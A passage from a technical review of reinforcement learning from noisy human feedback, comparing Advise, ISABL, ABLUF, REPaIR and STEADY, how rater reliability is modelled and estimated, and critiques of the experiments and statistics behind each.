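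The comparison favours Advise in one respect, because Advise received the true value of C in every condition while the other methods kept the settings that had worked best with perfect labels. The researchers reply that knowing C would not have shown them how to set r or the two other parameters, which also depend on the size of the game. They checked this on a 6-by-6 Frogger with four cars and 33,360 states. With the old settings, all three rival methods performed about the same as the agent without feedback, while Advise still learned faster. This is a fair defence of Advise's convenience, but the experiments can't separate the benefit of treating feedback as labels from the benefit of knowing how reliable it is.

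### The wrong C

In practice, the true C is unknown. Griffith and colleagues therefore ran the moderate case again, with a true C of 0.8, but set Advise's estimate of C to 0.55, 0.8 or 1. With an estimate of 0.55, the agent learned about as slowly as it did without any feedback. With an estimate of 1, it learned faster in both games than it did with the correct value.

That is odd for a method valued for weighting evidence correctly. One possible reason is that the agent's own estimate, from Bayesian Q-learning, is overconfident. The product would then give the labels too little weight, and exaggerating C would restore the balance. Action Biasing's win in moderate Pac-Man fits this explanation, because that method also gave the labels too much influence.

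Overestimating C is still risky in general. As the assumed C approaches 1, the labels increasingly favour only the action with the best tally. A single mistaken "wrong" can then drop the best action below actions that nobody has labelled, and the agent will avoid the best action until those others also receive "wrong" labels. This happens quickly when every second action is labelled, but if labels are rare, the agent may keep a poor policy for a long time. The researchers recommend an estimate slightly above the true value, which is hard to choose without knowing that value.

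### What the label discards

In the earlier example, the three routes have long-run values of 2, 5 and 9. A rater who labels correctness marks the routes worth 2 and 5 "wrong", so the labels don't record that 5 is better than 2. The tallies can even rank them in the wrong order. If the agent takes the middle route five times and the worst route once, and every trip earns a "wrong", the tallies are −5 and −1. At C = 0.8, this makes the worst route 256 times as likely as the middle one to be the best. That inference is correct about which route is best, because there is more evidence against the middle one, but it is a bad guide to which is second best. If roadworks close the route worth 9, the agent has to rely on its own experience to choose between the other two.

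For the same reason, the labels don't distinguish near misses from serious mistakes. A move that adds one extra step gets the same "wrong" label as a move into the ghost. If a lenient rater marks the slower move "right", Advise treats that label as an error.

Advise also misinterprets feedback from raters who, like those in the virtual-dog experiment, judge an action against the learner's past behaviour. It treats feedback as a label for whether an action is the best one, so it counts praise for a mediocre action as a mistake, even if the action improves on what the agent did before.

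Using a single value of C loses more information than any of these, at least when cases differ widely in difficulty. Suppose a rater is right 98% of the time on obvious moves and 62% of the time on close calls, and the two are equally common. The overall C is 0.8, so after one "right" label Advise gives an 80% probability that the move is right in both cases, when it should give 98% for an obvious move and 62% for a close call. With a constant C, each label carries 0.28 bits. If the algorithm knew which moves were obvious and modelled reliability case by case, the average would be 0.45 bits, about 60% more information from the same labels.

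Whitehill's formula, which multiplies a rater's skill by an item's easiness, does this. But *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) points out that accuracy under the formula falls to 50% on the hardest items and no lower, as long as the rater has some skill. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) argues for also trying the standard models from educational testing, in which difficulty shifts the accuracy curve instead of flattening it. In the simplest of these, a rater with skill 1 facing an item of difficulty 3 is right only 12% of the time. That describes a trick question, where people with some skill do worse than chance because they all fall for the same wrong answer.

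Advise also assumes that each label is independent evidence. Five "right" labels from one rater with C = 0.8 give a 99.9% probability that the action is right. If the rater has misunderstood the position and repeats the same mistake, the five labels provide little more evidence than one, and the probability should be close to 80%. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues acknowledge this simplification in a footnote to *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), the first test of the algorithm with real people.

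### Real teachers, and what their silence means

Cederborg and colleagues recruited 26 volunteers on campus. After playing Pac-Man for five minutes and practising on one video, each volunteer watched the same recordings of games on two boards and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The researchers then used each person's labels to guide new agents through 1,000 games, setting C to 0.7 and applying the version of the formula that allows several good actions in a state. For comparison, a program that knew one winning strategy labelled the same recordings.

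| Source of labels | Average score, board 2 | Average score, board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Program | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

People did better than the program, although the researchers had expected them to do worse. This was probably because the program, though perfectly consistent, marked every departure from its own strategy as bad, including moves that belonged to other winning strategies. People seem to have judged whether the move itself was good.

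The paper calculates its margins of error, about 1 point on board 2 and 4 points on board 3, as if 30 computer runs with the same person's labels were 30 independent results. Even if all the variation came from differences between people, the margins would be about 6 and 22 points, still smaller than the people's leads of 18 and 41, so the result looks solid for these two boards. It doesn't show that C = 0.7 was accurate, because the researchers chose that value in advance and did not report each person's error rate.

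On average, the volunteers stayed silent on 30% of the moves. Advise ignores silence, as the early versions of TAMER did. The researchers tried counting silence as "good" and as "bad", and agents learned best when it counted as "good". This was true even with labels from people who had been told the agent would take silence as "bad".

A check by the researchers weakens the case that people mean approval when they say nothing. They created one set of labels that called every recorded move good and another that called every move bad, and the all-good set worked better. The recorded moves were better than random ones, so anything that steered the agent towards them helped, whatever the rater meant. Telling people that silence would mean "good" also made their labels less useful, which suggests that it is easier to change how an algorithm treats silence than to change how people use it.

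### Estimating C during training

An agent that also receives a reward can estimate C without an answer key by comparing a rater's labels with its own experience or with other raters' labels. If the game's rewards increasingly favour going left and one rater keeps calling left "wrong", that rater's C is probably low.

*Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback* (Yamagata, Santos-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) first used this idea with sensors as the raters. A wristband had to choose between a low-power and a high-power way of recognising its wearer's activity, and cameras and motion detectors in the house supplied the labels. A follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021), returned to Pac-Man with eight simulated raters whose C ranged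 from 0.2 to 0.9. The estimates of C converged on the true values. In tests with one rater at a time, a rater with C = 0.2 was about as useful as one with C = 0.8 once the algorithm had estimated C, as the information formula predicts. Fixing C at 0.8 for a rater with a very different C severely impaired learning.

Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replace the single estimate of each C with a probability distribution, so that the algorithm also tracks how sure it is. The calculation goes round in a loop:

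1. Take the agent's current policy as the starting probability that each action is best.
2. For each rater, add up the labels that were probably correct. A "right" label on an action with a 70% chance of being best counts as 0.7 of a correct label and 0.3 of an incorrect one.
3. Update the distribution of that rater's C from these two totals.
4. Recalculate the probability that each action is best, weighting each rater's labels by the new estimate of C and multiplying by the agent's policy.
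5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the numbers settle, then use the result to choose actions.

The loop needs a starting belief about C, and the researchers assumed that every rater is right 90% of the time, as firmly as if 100 labels had already confirmed it. Like the assumption Whitehill's group made, this helps rule out a solution with every answer reversed. But it makes the algorithm slow to detect a bad rater. Even if the agent already knew which actions were best, a rater who was right 30% of the time would have to give 200 labels before the estimate fell to 50%. Until then, the algorithm would favour the actions that rater wrongly approved of.

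To test the estimation on its own, Erskine and colleagues trained Pac-Man agents with a simulated rater whose true C was 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2. Agents that assumed 0.8 did badly when the true value was different, while agents that estimated C did well at all four values. The best result of all came from agents that assumed 0.8 when that was the true value, so a designer who knows C should use the known value instead of estimating it.

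In their remaining experiments, the agent asks after each game for labels on the actions it is least sure of. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, the agent chose insulin doses, and five simulated raters with C between 0.3 and 0.9 labelled them. For the simulated adult, blood sugar stayed in the healthy range 60.6% of the time during training without feedback, 80.4% with feedback on random actions, and 88.6% with feedback on uncertain ones. For the simulated child, the figures were 36.7%, 49.5% and 54.4%. Asking about uncertain actions clearly helped here, but it made almost no difference in a taxi game with many good routes. Both kinds of feedback included the estimation of C, so these figures don't measure how much the estimation contributed.

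The raters in these experiments were all programs that made random mistakes at a constant rate, as the algorithm assumes. People whose accuracy depends on the case would be a harder test, and Erskine and colleagues list data from people as future work. The 2021 paper had suggested estimating C separately for groups of similar states, to catch a rater who is unreliable only in certain situations.

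Without a reward from the environment, the labels have to be compared with something else. In *CANDERE-COACH*, Li, Das and Taylor (2024) train a classifier on a small set of correct labels and use it to predict the others. The algorithm keeps the labels that agree best with the predictions and flips those that disagree most. Agents could learn with up to 40% of the labels wrong, but the method requires the error rate in advance and again assumes that it is constant. In a pole-balancing task with an unlimited supply of labels, an ordinary version of COACH also eventually learned with 40% of them wrong and no correction.

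*Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, by Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, presents REPaIR, an algorithm that replaces the constant C with a level of trust for each state and action. REPaIR records the highest total reward of any attempt that included a given action and label. If that total is high, it assigns high trust to praise for the action and low trust to criticism of it, and if the total is low, it does the reverse. It then keeps labels with high trust, flips those with very low trust and discards the rest. The rule is crude because a pointless detour during a successful attempt gets the same credit as the moves that made the attempt succeed. The rule also works only if the reward is correct.

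In a simulated sorting task, the researchers made the labels wrong in some states and right in others, then compared REPaIR with ten fixed values of C between 0.01 and 0.99. When the labels were correct in 40% of the states, REPaIR beat all ten. When they were correct everywhere, it beat six and lost to three. A designer who trusted the rater would not choose several of those values, so the number of wins somewhat overstates REPaIR's advantage.

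They also tested REPaIR on a robot arm learning to grasp a cup, with a camera system supplying the labels. The arm completely blocked the camera's view of the cup in a quarter of its positions, so labeling errors depended on the state, matching REPaIR's assumption. REPaIR's average score was 1,788, compared with 1,680 for policy shaping with C = 0.8 and 1,027 with C = 0.2. With five runs of each, the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.44).

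## Approval that fades with distance from the best action: the ABLUF experiments

Advise gives a slightly wrong action the same label as a very wrong one, but people often approve of actions that are close to the best. Someone who likes a lamp at half brightness will probably approve of a slightly brighter setting too, and may not be able to tell the two apart. *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback* (He, Chen and An, 2020) introduced an algorithm called ABLUF (Adaptive Bayesian Learning with Uncertain Feedback), in which the chance of praise falls smoothly as an action gets further from the rater's favourite. In the experiments, the same people trained ABLUF and two rivals, UCB and ISABL, by responding to each action with "good", "bad" or no feedback.

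### Averages and single right answers

UCB, short for upper confidence bound, is a general method for choosing among options with unknown payoffs, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed. It has no model of people. He and colleagues gave it +1 for praise, −1 for criticism and 0 for silence, and it kept an average for each action, much as TAMER does. Unlike TAMER, it also explores deliberately. In the standard version, which *Improved Regret Bounds for the Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem* sets out, the algorithm tries every option once and then picks the one with the highest value of

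average + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of trials so far and n is the number of times it has chosen that option. The second term is a bonus for options it has rarely tried.

ISABL treats feedback as evidence about a single right action. It comes from Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, who wanted to use the information in a rater's silence. In their model, the rater first decides whether the action is right and gets this wrong with probability ε, which does the same job as 1 − C in Advise. The rater then either responds or stays silent. If q₊ is the chance of silence after an action the rater thinks is right, and q₋ is the chance after one they think is wrong, the probabilities are:

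| Feedback | If the action is right | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" | (1 − ε)(1 − q₊) | ε(1 − q₊) |
| "Bad" | ε(1 − q₋) | (1 − ε)(1 − q₋) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)q₊ + εq₋ | εq₊ + (1 − ε)q₋ |

A rater with q₊ = 0.1, q₋ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 praises most right actions but rarely criticises wrong ones. This rater stays silent with probability 0.18 after a right action and 0.82 after a wrong one. A single silence therefore divides the odds that the action is right by 4.6, and an explicit "bad" divides them by 9. If q₊ = q₋, silence leaves the odds unchanged.

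SABL, the basic algorithm, needs to know q₊ and q₋ in advance. ISABL infers them from the rater's responses to actions whose correctness it has already worked out. Loftin's group tested both with volunteers, many from dog-training forums, who taught a virtual dog to run toward whichever edge of the screen a rat was coming from. In 125 of 227 training sessions, the volunteers mostly praised right actions and stayed silent on wrong ones. In 93 they usually responded to both, and in 6 they mainly criticised. In a later study with paid online workers (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015, *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*), 85% of the sessions with the dog had frequent feedback of both kinds. So the meaning of silence differs between groups of people as well as between individuals.

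In the first volunteer study, SABL learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two algorithms that averaged feedback as numbers. SABL ignored silence in this study, so interpreting silence can't explain its lead. It also used only the last response to each action, which let people correct a slip, while the averaging algorithms added up every press. In the second study, ISABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%, which supports inferring what silence means.

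Both algorithms still treat all wrong actions as equally wrong. Loftin and colleagues say that in their model one action can be more likely than another to be the correct one, but not more correct.

### ABLUF's formulas

ABLUF needs the actions to have an order, like the settings of a dimmer switch. Let d be the distance between the chosen action and the rater's favourite, counted in steps. Then

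P(praise) = μ₊ e^(−d² / 2σ²)

P(criticism) = μ₋ [1 − (1 − ε) e^(−d² / 2σ²)]

P(silence) = 1 − P(praise) − P(criticism)

Here μ₊ is the chance of praise for the favourite itself, μ₋ is the highest chance of criticism, which applies to actions far away, and σ is the width of the region the rater tends to approve of. In ABLUF, ε is a small constant, 0.01, that leaves a slight chance of criticism even for the favourite. With μ₊ = 0.9, μ₋ = 0.5 and σ = 1, the formulas give:

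| Distance from the favourite | Praise | Criticism | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.005 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

This rater praises more readily than they criticise, so silence is a sign that the action was some distance from the best one. If μ₋ were also 0.9, the probability of silence would be about 0.1 at every distance, and the learner could infer almost nothing from silence.

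According to He and colleagues, silence may mean that an action was "not bad (but also not good)". But in their formula, the chance of silence either rises or falls steadily with distance from the best action, so it can't be highest for middling actions.

The width σ can also be large for two different reasons. A rater may praise a neighbouring action because they can't tell it from their favourite, or because they can tell but don't mind. Only the first is a lack of reliability, but ABLUF can treat them alike when finding the favourite.

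### What one "good" tells each model

Suppose a lamp has ten levels, each equally likely to be the rater's favourite, and the rater presses "good" at level 5. UCB now has an average of +1 for level 5 and still knows nothing about the other nine. The other two models give each level a probability of being the favourite:

| Level | ISABL, ε = 0.1 | ABLUF, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 5.4% |
| 4 | 5.6% | 24% |
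| 5 | 50% | 40% |
| 6 | 5.6% | 24% |
| 7 | 5.6% | 5.4% |
| 10 | 5.6% | under 0.001% |

ABLUF assigns a lower probability than ISABL to level 5 being the favourite, but a higher probability to the favourite being level 4, 5 or 6 (88%, compared with 61% for ISABL). If the feedback at level 5 is "bad" instead, ISABL rules out little except level 5, whereas ABLUF also lowers levels 4 and 6 to about 5% each and moves the search further from level 5.

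The models differ even more if the rater praises levels 4 and 6 once each. Under ISABL, at least one of these presses must be a mistake, and levels 4 and 6 each have a 35% chance of being the favourite. Under ABLUF, praise for one level is also evidence for nearby levels, which a strict right-or-wrong reading leaves out. The most likely favourite is therefore level 5, at 56%, although nobody has tried it.

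The same property makes ABLUF sensitive to slips. If a rater has only given praise, the most likely favourite under ABLUF is the level nearest the average of the praised levels, whatever the value of σ. Someone who likes level 5 but accidentally praises level 10 would have to praise level 5 ten times before the estimate returned to it, unless they also criticised the levels in between. ISABL would favour level 5 after the second correct press, because it allows for a 10% error rate at any distance. Loftin and colleagues estimated that 8.5% of the volunteers' explicit responses and 3.4% of the online workers' were wrong, and one participant reported "hitting the wrong buttons". A model with both a smooth curve and a fixed chance of error would cover approval that fades with distance as well as accidental presses.

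### Estimating the favourite and the width together

The learner doesn't know σ in advance, and it can't measure σ without knowing which action is the favourite. ABLUF therefore alternates between the two:

1. Start with a random guess at the favourite action in each state and a starting value for σ.
2. Take the guessed favourite in the current state and record the feedback.
3. Hold σ fixed. For each state, calculate how well each possible favourite would explain the recorded feedback, averaging over the possible values of μ₊ and μ₋. Values that fit the rater's whole history count for more. Choose the best explanation and repeat until the guesses stop changing.
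4. Hold the guesses fixed. Compare how often the rater has praised each action with how often they have praised the guessed favourite, do the same for criticism relative to the action furthest away, and move σ a little towards the value that fits these ratios.
5. Return to step 2.

Step 3 is a form of expectation-maximisation, a standard method for estimating some quantities when other relevant ones are unknown. Step 4 uses ratios because μ₊ and μ₋ then cancel out. If a rater praises their favourite action 90% of the time and an action one step away 50% of the time, the ratio is 0.56, which corresponds to a σ of 0.92.

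Because μ₊ and μ₋ describe the person rather than the situation, feedback in one state helps the algorithm interpret feedback in another. ABLUF also uses a single σ for all states, so it would misjudge someone who is fussy about the light when reading but hardly notices it when talking.

### Training a virtual dog

In the first experiment, 40 people trained a virtual dog to catch rats. A rat appeared at one of four edges of the screen and ran to one of six points along it, while the dog chose which point to run to. Each edge had a hidden best point, and the rat's position followed a bell curve around it. If the best point was the third of the six, the rat ran there 40% of the time and to each of the neighbouring points 24% of the time. A trainer who judged the dog by a single attempt could easily praise the wrong point.

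Each participant trained all three algorithms in random order, without knowing which was which. They had up to 15 attempts per edge and could move on sooner if satisfied. ABLUF needed the fewest attempts, caught the most rats per attempt and ended closest to the best points. He and colleagues report p < 0.01 for all three measures but show the sizes of the differences only in graphs.

Comparing the algorithms on the same people is a strength because differences between raters can't explain the result. But the task suits ABLUF. The rats' positions follow the same kind of bell curve as ABLUF's formula for praise, so people who praised the dog for getting close to the rat would produce roughly the pattern that formula predicts.

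### Choosing the light in a room

In the second experiment, forty students taught each algorithm their real preferences for how bright a remotely controlled bulb should be while they read, watched videos and talked. The bulb had ten levels, from off to 99% of full brightness. In a fourth condition, the students set the level directly. When a student thought the light was right, they spent a minute in it to check that they still liked it.

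The researchers counted the steps needed and, as a measure of discomfort, added up the distances between the levels tried and the final one. The last column here shows that total divided by the number of steps.

| Method | Distance per state | Steps per state | Distance per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABLUF | 13.33 | 5.96 | 2.2 |
| Direct choice | 17.75 | 7.85 | 2.3 |
| ISABL | 23.22 | 8.21 | 2.8 |
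| UCB | 40.48 | 14.72 | 2.8 |

ABLUF beat every other method on distance and steps (p < 0.01). Its lead over direct choice is the most surprising result, because the students knew their own taste and ABLUF had to guess it. He et al. explain that people overshoot, for instance going from too bright to very dark, and then compare similar levels to find the one they like best. Per step, though, ABLUF's levels were hardly closer to the final one than the students' own choices, so it caused less discomfort mainly by finishing sooner.

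That could reflect a better search or a lower standard. A student choosing directly may keep comparing levels until they find their favourite, while a student judging a machine's suggestions may accept the first comfortable one. The researchers treat the final level as the favourite, so accepting a level early would improve ABLUF's score on both measures. They don't report whether each student ended at the same level with all four methods, which would have settled the question.

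### How much of the lead comes from the feedback model

Part of the gap between standard UCB's 14.72 steps and ABLUF's 5.96 comes from UCB's greater exploration rather than from averaging feedback. UCB has to try all ten levels before it can act on any feedback, which alone would account for ten of its steps. It also keeps returning to levels it has rarely tried, whereas ABLUF always takes its current best guess. An algorithm that averaged feedback but explored less would probably have finished sooner than UCB.

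It is also unclear which version of UCB the students used. The paper prints the bonus with its two counts swapped, so that it grows as the algorithm chooses a level more often, though this may be a misprint. But the paper also defines distance as a sum of squares, and trying all ten levels once would then give a total distance of at least 85, about twice the 40.48 reported for UCB. Either UCB didn't try every level or the reported distances aren't squared. Without squaring, trying each level once gives a total of at least 25, which is consistent with the reported figure.

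ISABL is a fairer comparison because it shares ABLUF's way of choosing actions and much of its estimation method. ABLUF needed 27% fewer steps than ISABL, but two differences could explain the gain. ABLUF assumes that raters praise near misses, and it also uses the order of the levels, whereas ISABL treats the ten levels as unrelated options. An experimenter could separate these effects by giving UCB or ISABL the order as well, for example by letting praise for one level raise the estimates for its neighbours. None of the experiments did this, so they show that graded praise and a known order work well together but not how much each contributes.

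ISABL's fixed error rate of 0.1 also matters. It is close to the 8.5% that Loftin's group measured among volunteers, but their task offered four directions, one of which was obviously correct. Neighbouring light levels are much harder to tell apart, so the same people would presumably make "errors" more often, mostly when the chosen level was close to the best one.

### Simulated raters and the wrong width

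To isolate the effect of σ, He and colleagues replaced the people with programs that followed ABLUF's formulas exactly and had a true σ of 1. They compared ABLUF, starting from σ = 3, with versions that kept σ fixed at 0.1, 1 or 3.

The version with σ fixed at its true value did best. ABLUF came next, ahead of UCB, ISABL and the versions with σ fixed at the wrong values, 0.1 and 3. At σ = 0.1, praise for an action one step from the favourite is about 10⁻²² times as likely as praise for the favourite, so the algorithm treats it as practically impossible. At σ = 3, that action gets praise 95% as often as the favourite, so praise gives little information about which action is the favourite.

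ABLUF's estimates of σ were mostly accurate, except in the smallest and largest settings. With two states and three actions, it found the favourite actions before it had enough feedback to estimate σ well, so the error did no harm. With four states and nine actions, the limit of 15 steps per state was too short to find the favourites reliably. Because ABLUF alternates between estimating the favourites and estimating σ, wrong guesses about the favourites pushed its estimate of σ in the wrong direction.

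Another test used raters who didn't fit the model. Their chances of praising or criticising each action were random, except that the best action in each state was the most likely to be praised and the least likely to be criticised. ABLUF still beat UCB and ISABL, even though feedback on the other actions no longer depended on their distance from the best one. This is good evidence that ABLUF doesn't depend on the exact bell curve. But these raters still had one fixed favourite per state and responded to it with constant probabilities. The people in the experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues didn't meet that assumption either, because they rated the same step differently after watching good or bad behaviour.

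### Answers that don't lie on a line

ABLUF can calculate d only if the actions have a natural order. Light levels and points along an edge have one, but answers to open questions don't. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" differ by one word, but only the first is right. Two equally good pieces of advice may have no sentence in common. A program can measure how similar two texts are, but if two similar answers differ in the part that matters, praise for one is little evidence about the other.

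ABLUF also assumes a single favourite action in each state. If someone likes either dim or bright light for watching a film but dislikes anything in between, the average of the praised levels falls in the range they dislike.

Approval can still fade gradually if it depends on a behaviour's quality instead of its distance from the best action. Each behaviour gets a score S, and the rater says "good" if the score seems high enough. The behaviours don't need to be in any order, and any number of them can be equally good.

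### A score, a threshold and some noise

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, which uses simulated raters only, contains a formula for this. The score is a weighted mix of three qualities, such as stable posture and steady direction for a four-legged robot, and runs from 0 to 1. The probability of a "good" label is

P(good) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(S − η)))

where η is the threshold, set at 0.5, and β controls how sharply the rater separates the two sides. This is the cutpoint formula of Baur and colleagues with only one cutpoint and a logistic curve. As β grows, the curve turns into a step, and a noise-free label is the limit:

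| Score | β = 1 | β = 20 | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60% | 99.97% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 52% | 88% | 100% |
| 0.52 | 50.5% | 60% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 45% | 2% | 0% |

A noise-free rater gives "good" to scores of 0.52 and 0.9 every time, so even a thousand labels can't show which behaviour is better. With β = 20, the rater labels them "good" 60% and 99.97% of the time, respectively, and enough independent labels reveal the difference. Moderate noise can therefore preserve information about degree that a perfectly consistent rater's labels would lose. The learner has to know β to recover the actual scores, because the probability of each label depends only on the product of β and the score's distance from the threshold.

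The robotics experiments apply this rule as one of five kinds of noise, choosing one at random for each label. The others are flipping the label, skipping it, giving extra weight to the end of the clip, and replacing the label with 0.5 when the score is close to the threshold. The researchers set β to 1 at the lower noise level and 0.5 at the higher one. Since scores only run from 0 to 1, even a perfect clip is labeled "good" under this rule only 62% or 56% of the time, respectively. Together, the five kinds of noise alter 16% of the labels at the lower level and 28% at the higher one. These percentages don't show whether the mistakes resemble human ones, which would probably be concentrated near the threshold.

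The same curve can describe other kinds of yes-or-no feedback. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) includes a signal that switches a robot off. The probability of each choice is proportional to e^(β × reward), so the chance that a person stops the robot depends on how much better stopping is than letting it continue. The threshold here is the value of the halted behaviour.

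Other robotics projects collect finer labels from the start. For *The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026), people gave robot attempts partial credit in steps of 0.2, from 0 for no real progress to 1 for a completed task. A threshold at 0.5 would group an attempt scored 0.6 with the complete successes and one scored 0.4 with the complete failures. *FLORA* (2026) describes a model that scores attempts from 1 to 5. To get a continuous reward, the program averages the five scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. Like TAMER's average, this discards the spread, so an attempt with equal probabilities of scoring 1 or 5 gets the same 0.5 reward as one that is certain to score 3.

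## The same robot clips rated good or bad and from 0 to 10

A finer scale helps only if people use the extra steps consistently. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, tested this by showing the same robot videos to two groups of 45 online workers. One group labelled each clip "good" or "bad", and the other rated it from 0 to 10. Both groups watched all the clips again without knowing they were repeats, so the researchers could check how often people agreed with themselves.

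The clips showed a robot arm trying to press a green button. Each three-second clip contained a single movement, and the 100 clips made up six attempts, three of them successful. The researchers chose an easy task so that confusion about the goal wouldn't add to the inconsistency in the ratings. Three roboticists who tried the study beforehand didn't notice the repetition. Both groups took 29 to 30 minutes on average, so the finer scale added almost no time.

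### How often people repeated themselves

| Response | What counts as agreement | Observed | Random answers | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | Same label | 76.3% | 50% | 0.53 |
| 0 to 10 | Same number | 25.2% | 9% | 0.18 |
| 0 to 10 | Within 1 point | 58.2% | 26% | 0.44 |
| 0 to 10 | Within 2 points | 77.7% | 40% | 0.63 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that labels are more consistent than ratings if ratings have to match exactly, but that the difference disappears with a tolerance of two points (p = 0.775). The raw percentages can't be used to rank the two, because someone answering at random would score differently on each row. The fourth column gives that chance score, assuming all the options are equally likely. The last column rescales agreement so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On this measure, labels are more consistent than ratings at a tolerance of 1 and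 less consistent at a tolerance of 2, which is generous because it accepts any answer from 3 to 7 as a match for a 5.

Even the corrected figures are uncertain, because chance agreement also depends on which answers a person favours. Someone who ignored the videos and picked at random from 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 would repeat the same number 20% of the time, come within one point 52% of the time and within two points 76%. These rates are all close to the observed ones.

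The good-or-bad labels have the same problem. A worker who pressed "good" at random 86% of the time would give a clip the same label in both sessions about 76% of the time. So would a careful worker whose labels were right 86% of the time, if the errors in the two sessions were independent. The random labels carry no information about the robot, while the careful worker's labels carry about 0.42 bits each if good and bad movements are equally common.

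Plots of the participants' answers show agreement about particular clips, so they weren't simply guessing. But to compare the two scales fairly, one would have to calculate chance agreement from each person's own mix of answers, which the researchers don't report.

### Drift between sessions

For 74 of the 90 participants, the average response shifted by more than 0.5 points on the 0-to-10 scale, or by more than 5 percentage points in the share of "good" labels. Of these, 48 became more generous and 26 became harsher. The clips were identical, so the change came from the raters. A fixed function r(x) therefore cannot exactly describe the feedback of any of these 74 people, even over half an hour of watching one robot.

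Drift and random error need different corrections. A rater who adds exactly one point to every score in the second session has an exact self-agreement of zero, yet still ranks all the clips in the same order. Subtracting the rater's average for each session would correct this drift completely, but it would not correct errors from pressing the wrong buttons.

A statistical test found a significant change between sessions for 15 of the 45 people who gave labels and 27 of the 45 who gave ratings. Small shifts are easier to detect on a finer scale, which may account for some of the labels' apparent advantage. If someone becomes slightly more generous, their 6 may become a 7, while their "good" stays "good". The test also compared the overall mix of answers, not the answers clip by clip, so a person who changed 20 labels from good to bad and another 20 from bad to good would count as unchanged.

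The same reservations apply to differences between people. The average labeller's answers differed significantly from those of 58.1% of the other labellers, while the average rater's differed significantly from those of 84.4% of the other raters. Two raters who ranked every clip identically could still differ significantly if one used scores from 2 to 6 and the other from 5 to 9.

### No significant difference is not equality

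Yu and colleagues had expected ratings to be less useful for learning than labels. They measured how well each correlated with the quantities that three kinds of algorithm estimate: an action's long-run value relative to the alternatives (TAMER), its rank among the available actions (policy shaping) and its advantage (COACH). The correlations for ratings and labels did not differ significantly (p = 0.97, 0.75 and 0.81).

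This doesn't show that the two scales are equally good. With 45 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between the average correlations is about 0.4 standard deviations either way, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate advantage for either scale. To show that the scales are equally good, they would have had to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, then show that the whole margin of error falls within that limit.

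They also used rank correlation, which ignores the distances between scores and limits how well labels can do. If the target takes many different values and half the clips are good, perfect labels reach a correlation of only 0.87, while perfect 0-to-10 ratings could come very close to 1. Equal correlations might therefore mean that noise in the ratings roughly cancelled the benefit of their extra detail.

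A high correlation with the true reward also doesn't guarantee good training. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), Metz, Geiszl and colleagues trained simulated robots on rewards learned from simulated feedback and found little relation between this correlation and the robots' performance. The rewards learned for Ant, a four-legged robot, correlated well with the true reward, but it performed poorly. Humanoid performed close to expert level even though its correlations were lower.

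### How STEADY sorts and weights ratings

If the ratings contain useful detail mixed with noise and personal habits, a program may be able to extract it. Yu and colleagues designed STEADY (Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics) for this purpose. It converts one person's ratings into weighted good and bad labels:

1. Put the first 20 ratings into two groups. Ratings above their average are positive and the others are negative.
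2. Try each new rating in both groups, and keep it in the one that leaves the groups further apart. The program measures this with the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the ratings in one group would have to move, on average, to match the other group.
3. Give the rating a weight. The weight is above 1 if the rating lies beyond its own group's average, on the side away from the other group, and usually below 1 if it lies between the two averages.
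4. If the rating is within three standard deviations of both groups' averages, move the lowest positive rating to the negative group and the highest negative rating to the positive group, unless the new rating is itself the extreme one. This lets the program revise earlier decisions.
5. Multiply the weight by +1 or −1 and pass the result to the learning algorithm.

The dividing line between good and bad therefore depends on the person. A 6 is probably a criticism from someone who usually gives 8 to 10, but it is praise from someone who rarely goes above 5.

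Suppose a rater's positive scores follow a bell curve with an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 1, and their negative scores average 3. The published formula then gives a 9 a weight of 1.84, a 7 a weight of 0.84 and a 6 a weight of 0.98. The 6 gets more weight than the 7 even though it is closer to the negative scores. This contradicts the method's purpose and may be due to a misprint in the formula.

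STEADY calls the weight a confidence, but it does not measure reliability in the sense of cᵢ(x), because the program never checks whether the person gives the same clip the same rating twice. Someone who gave 0s and 10s at random would always receive high weights.

### What the robot learned from each version

The researchers trained 45 TAMER agents on each of five versions of the feedback, using one person's answers for each agent. They then ran every agent ten times on the real robot. The return, calculated from a hand-written reward, could range from −50 to 14.

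| Alternative to STEADY | STEADY's lead in average return |
|---|---|
| Good/bad labels from the other group | 4.22 |
| Ratings minus 5, otherwise unchanged | 5.12 |
| Ratings turned into labels at 5 | 4.99 |
| Ratings turned into labels at the average of a 20-rating window | 6.07 |

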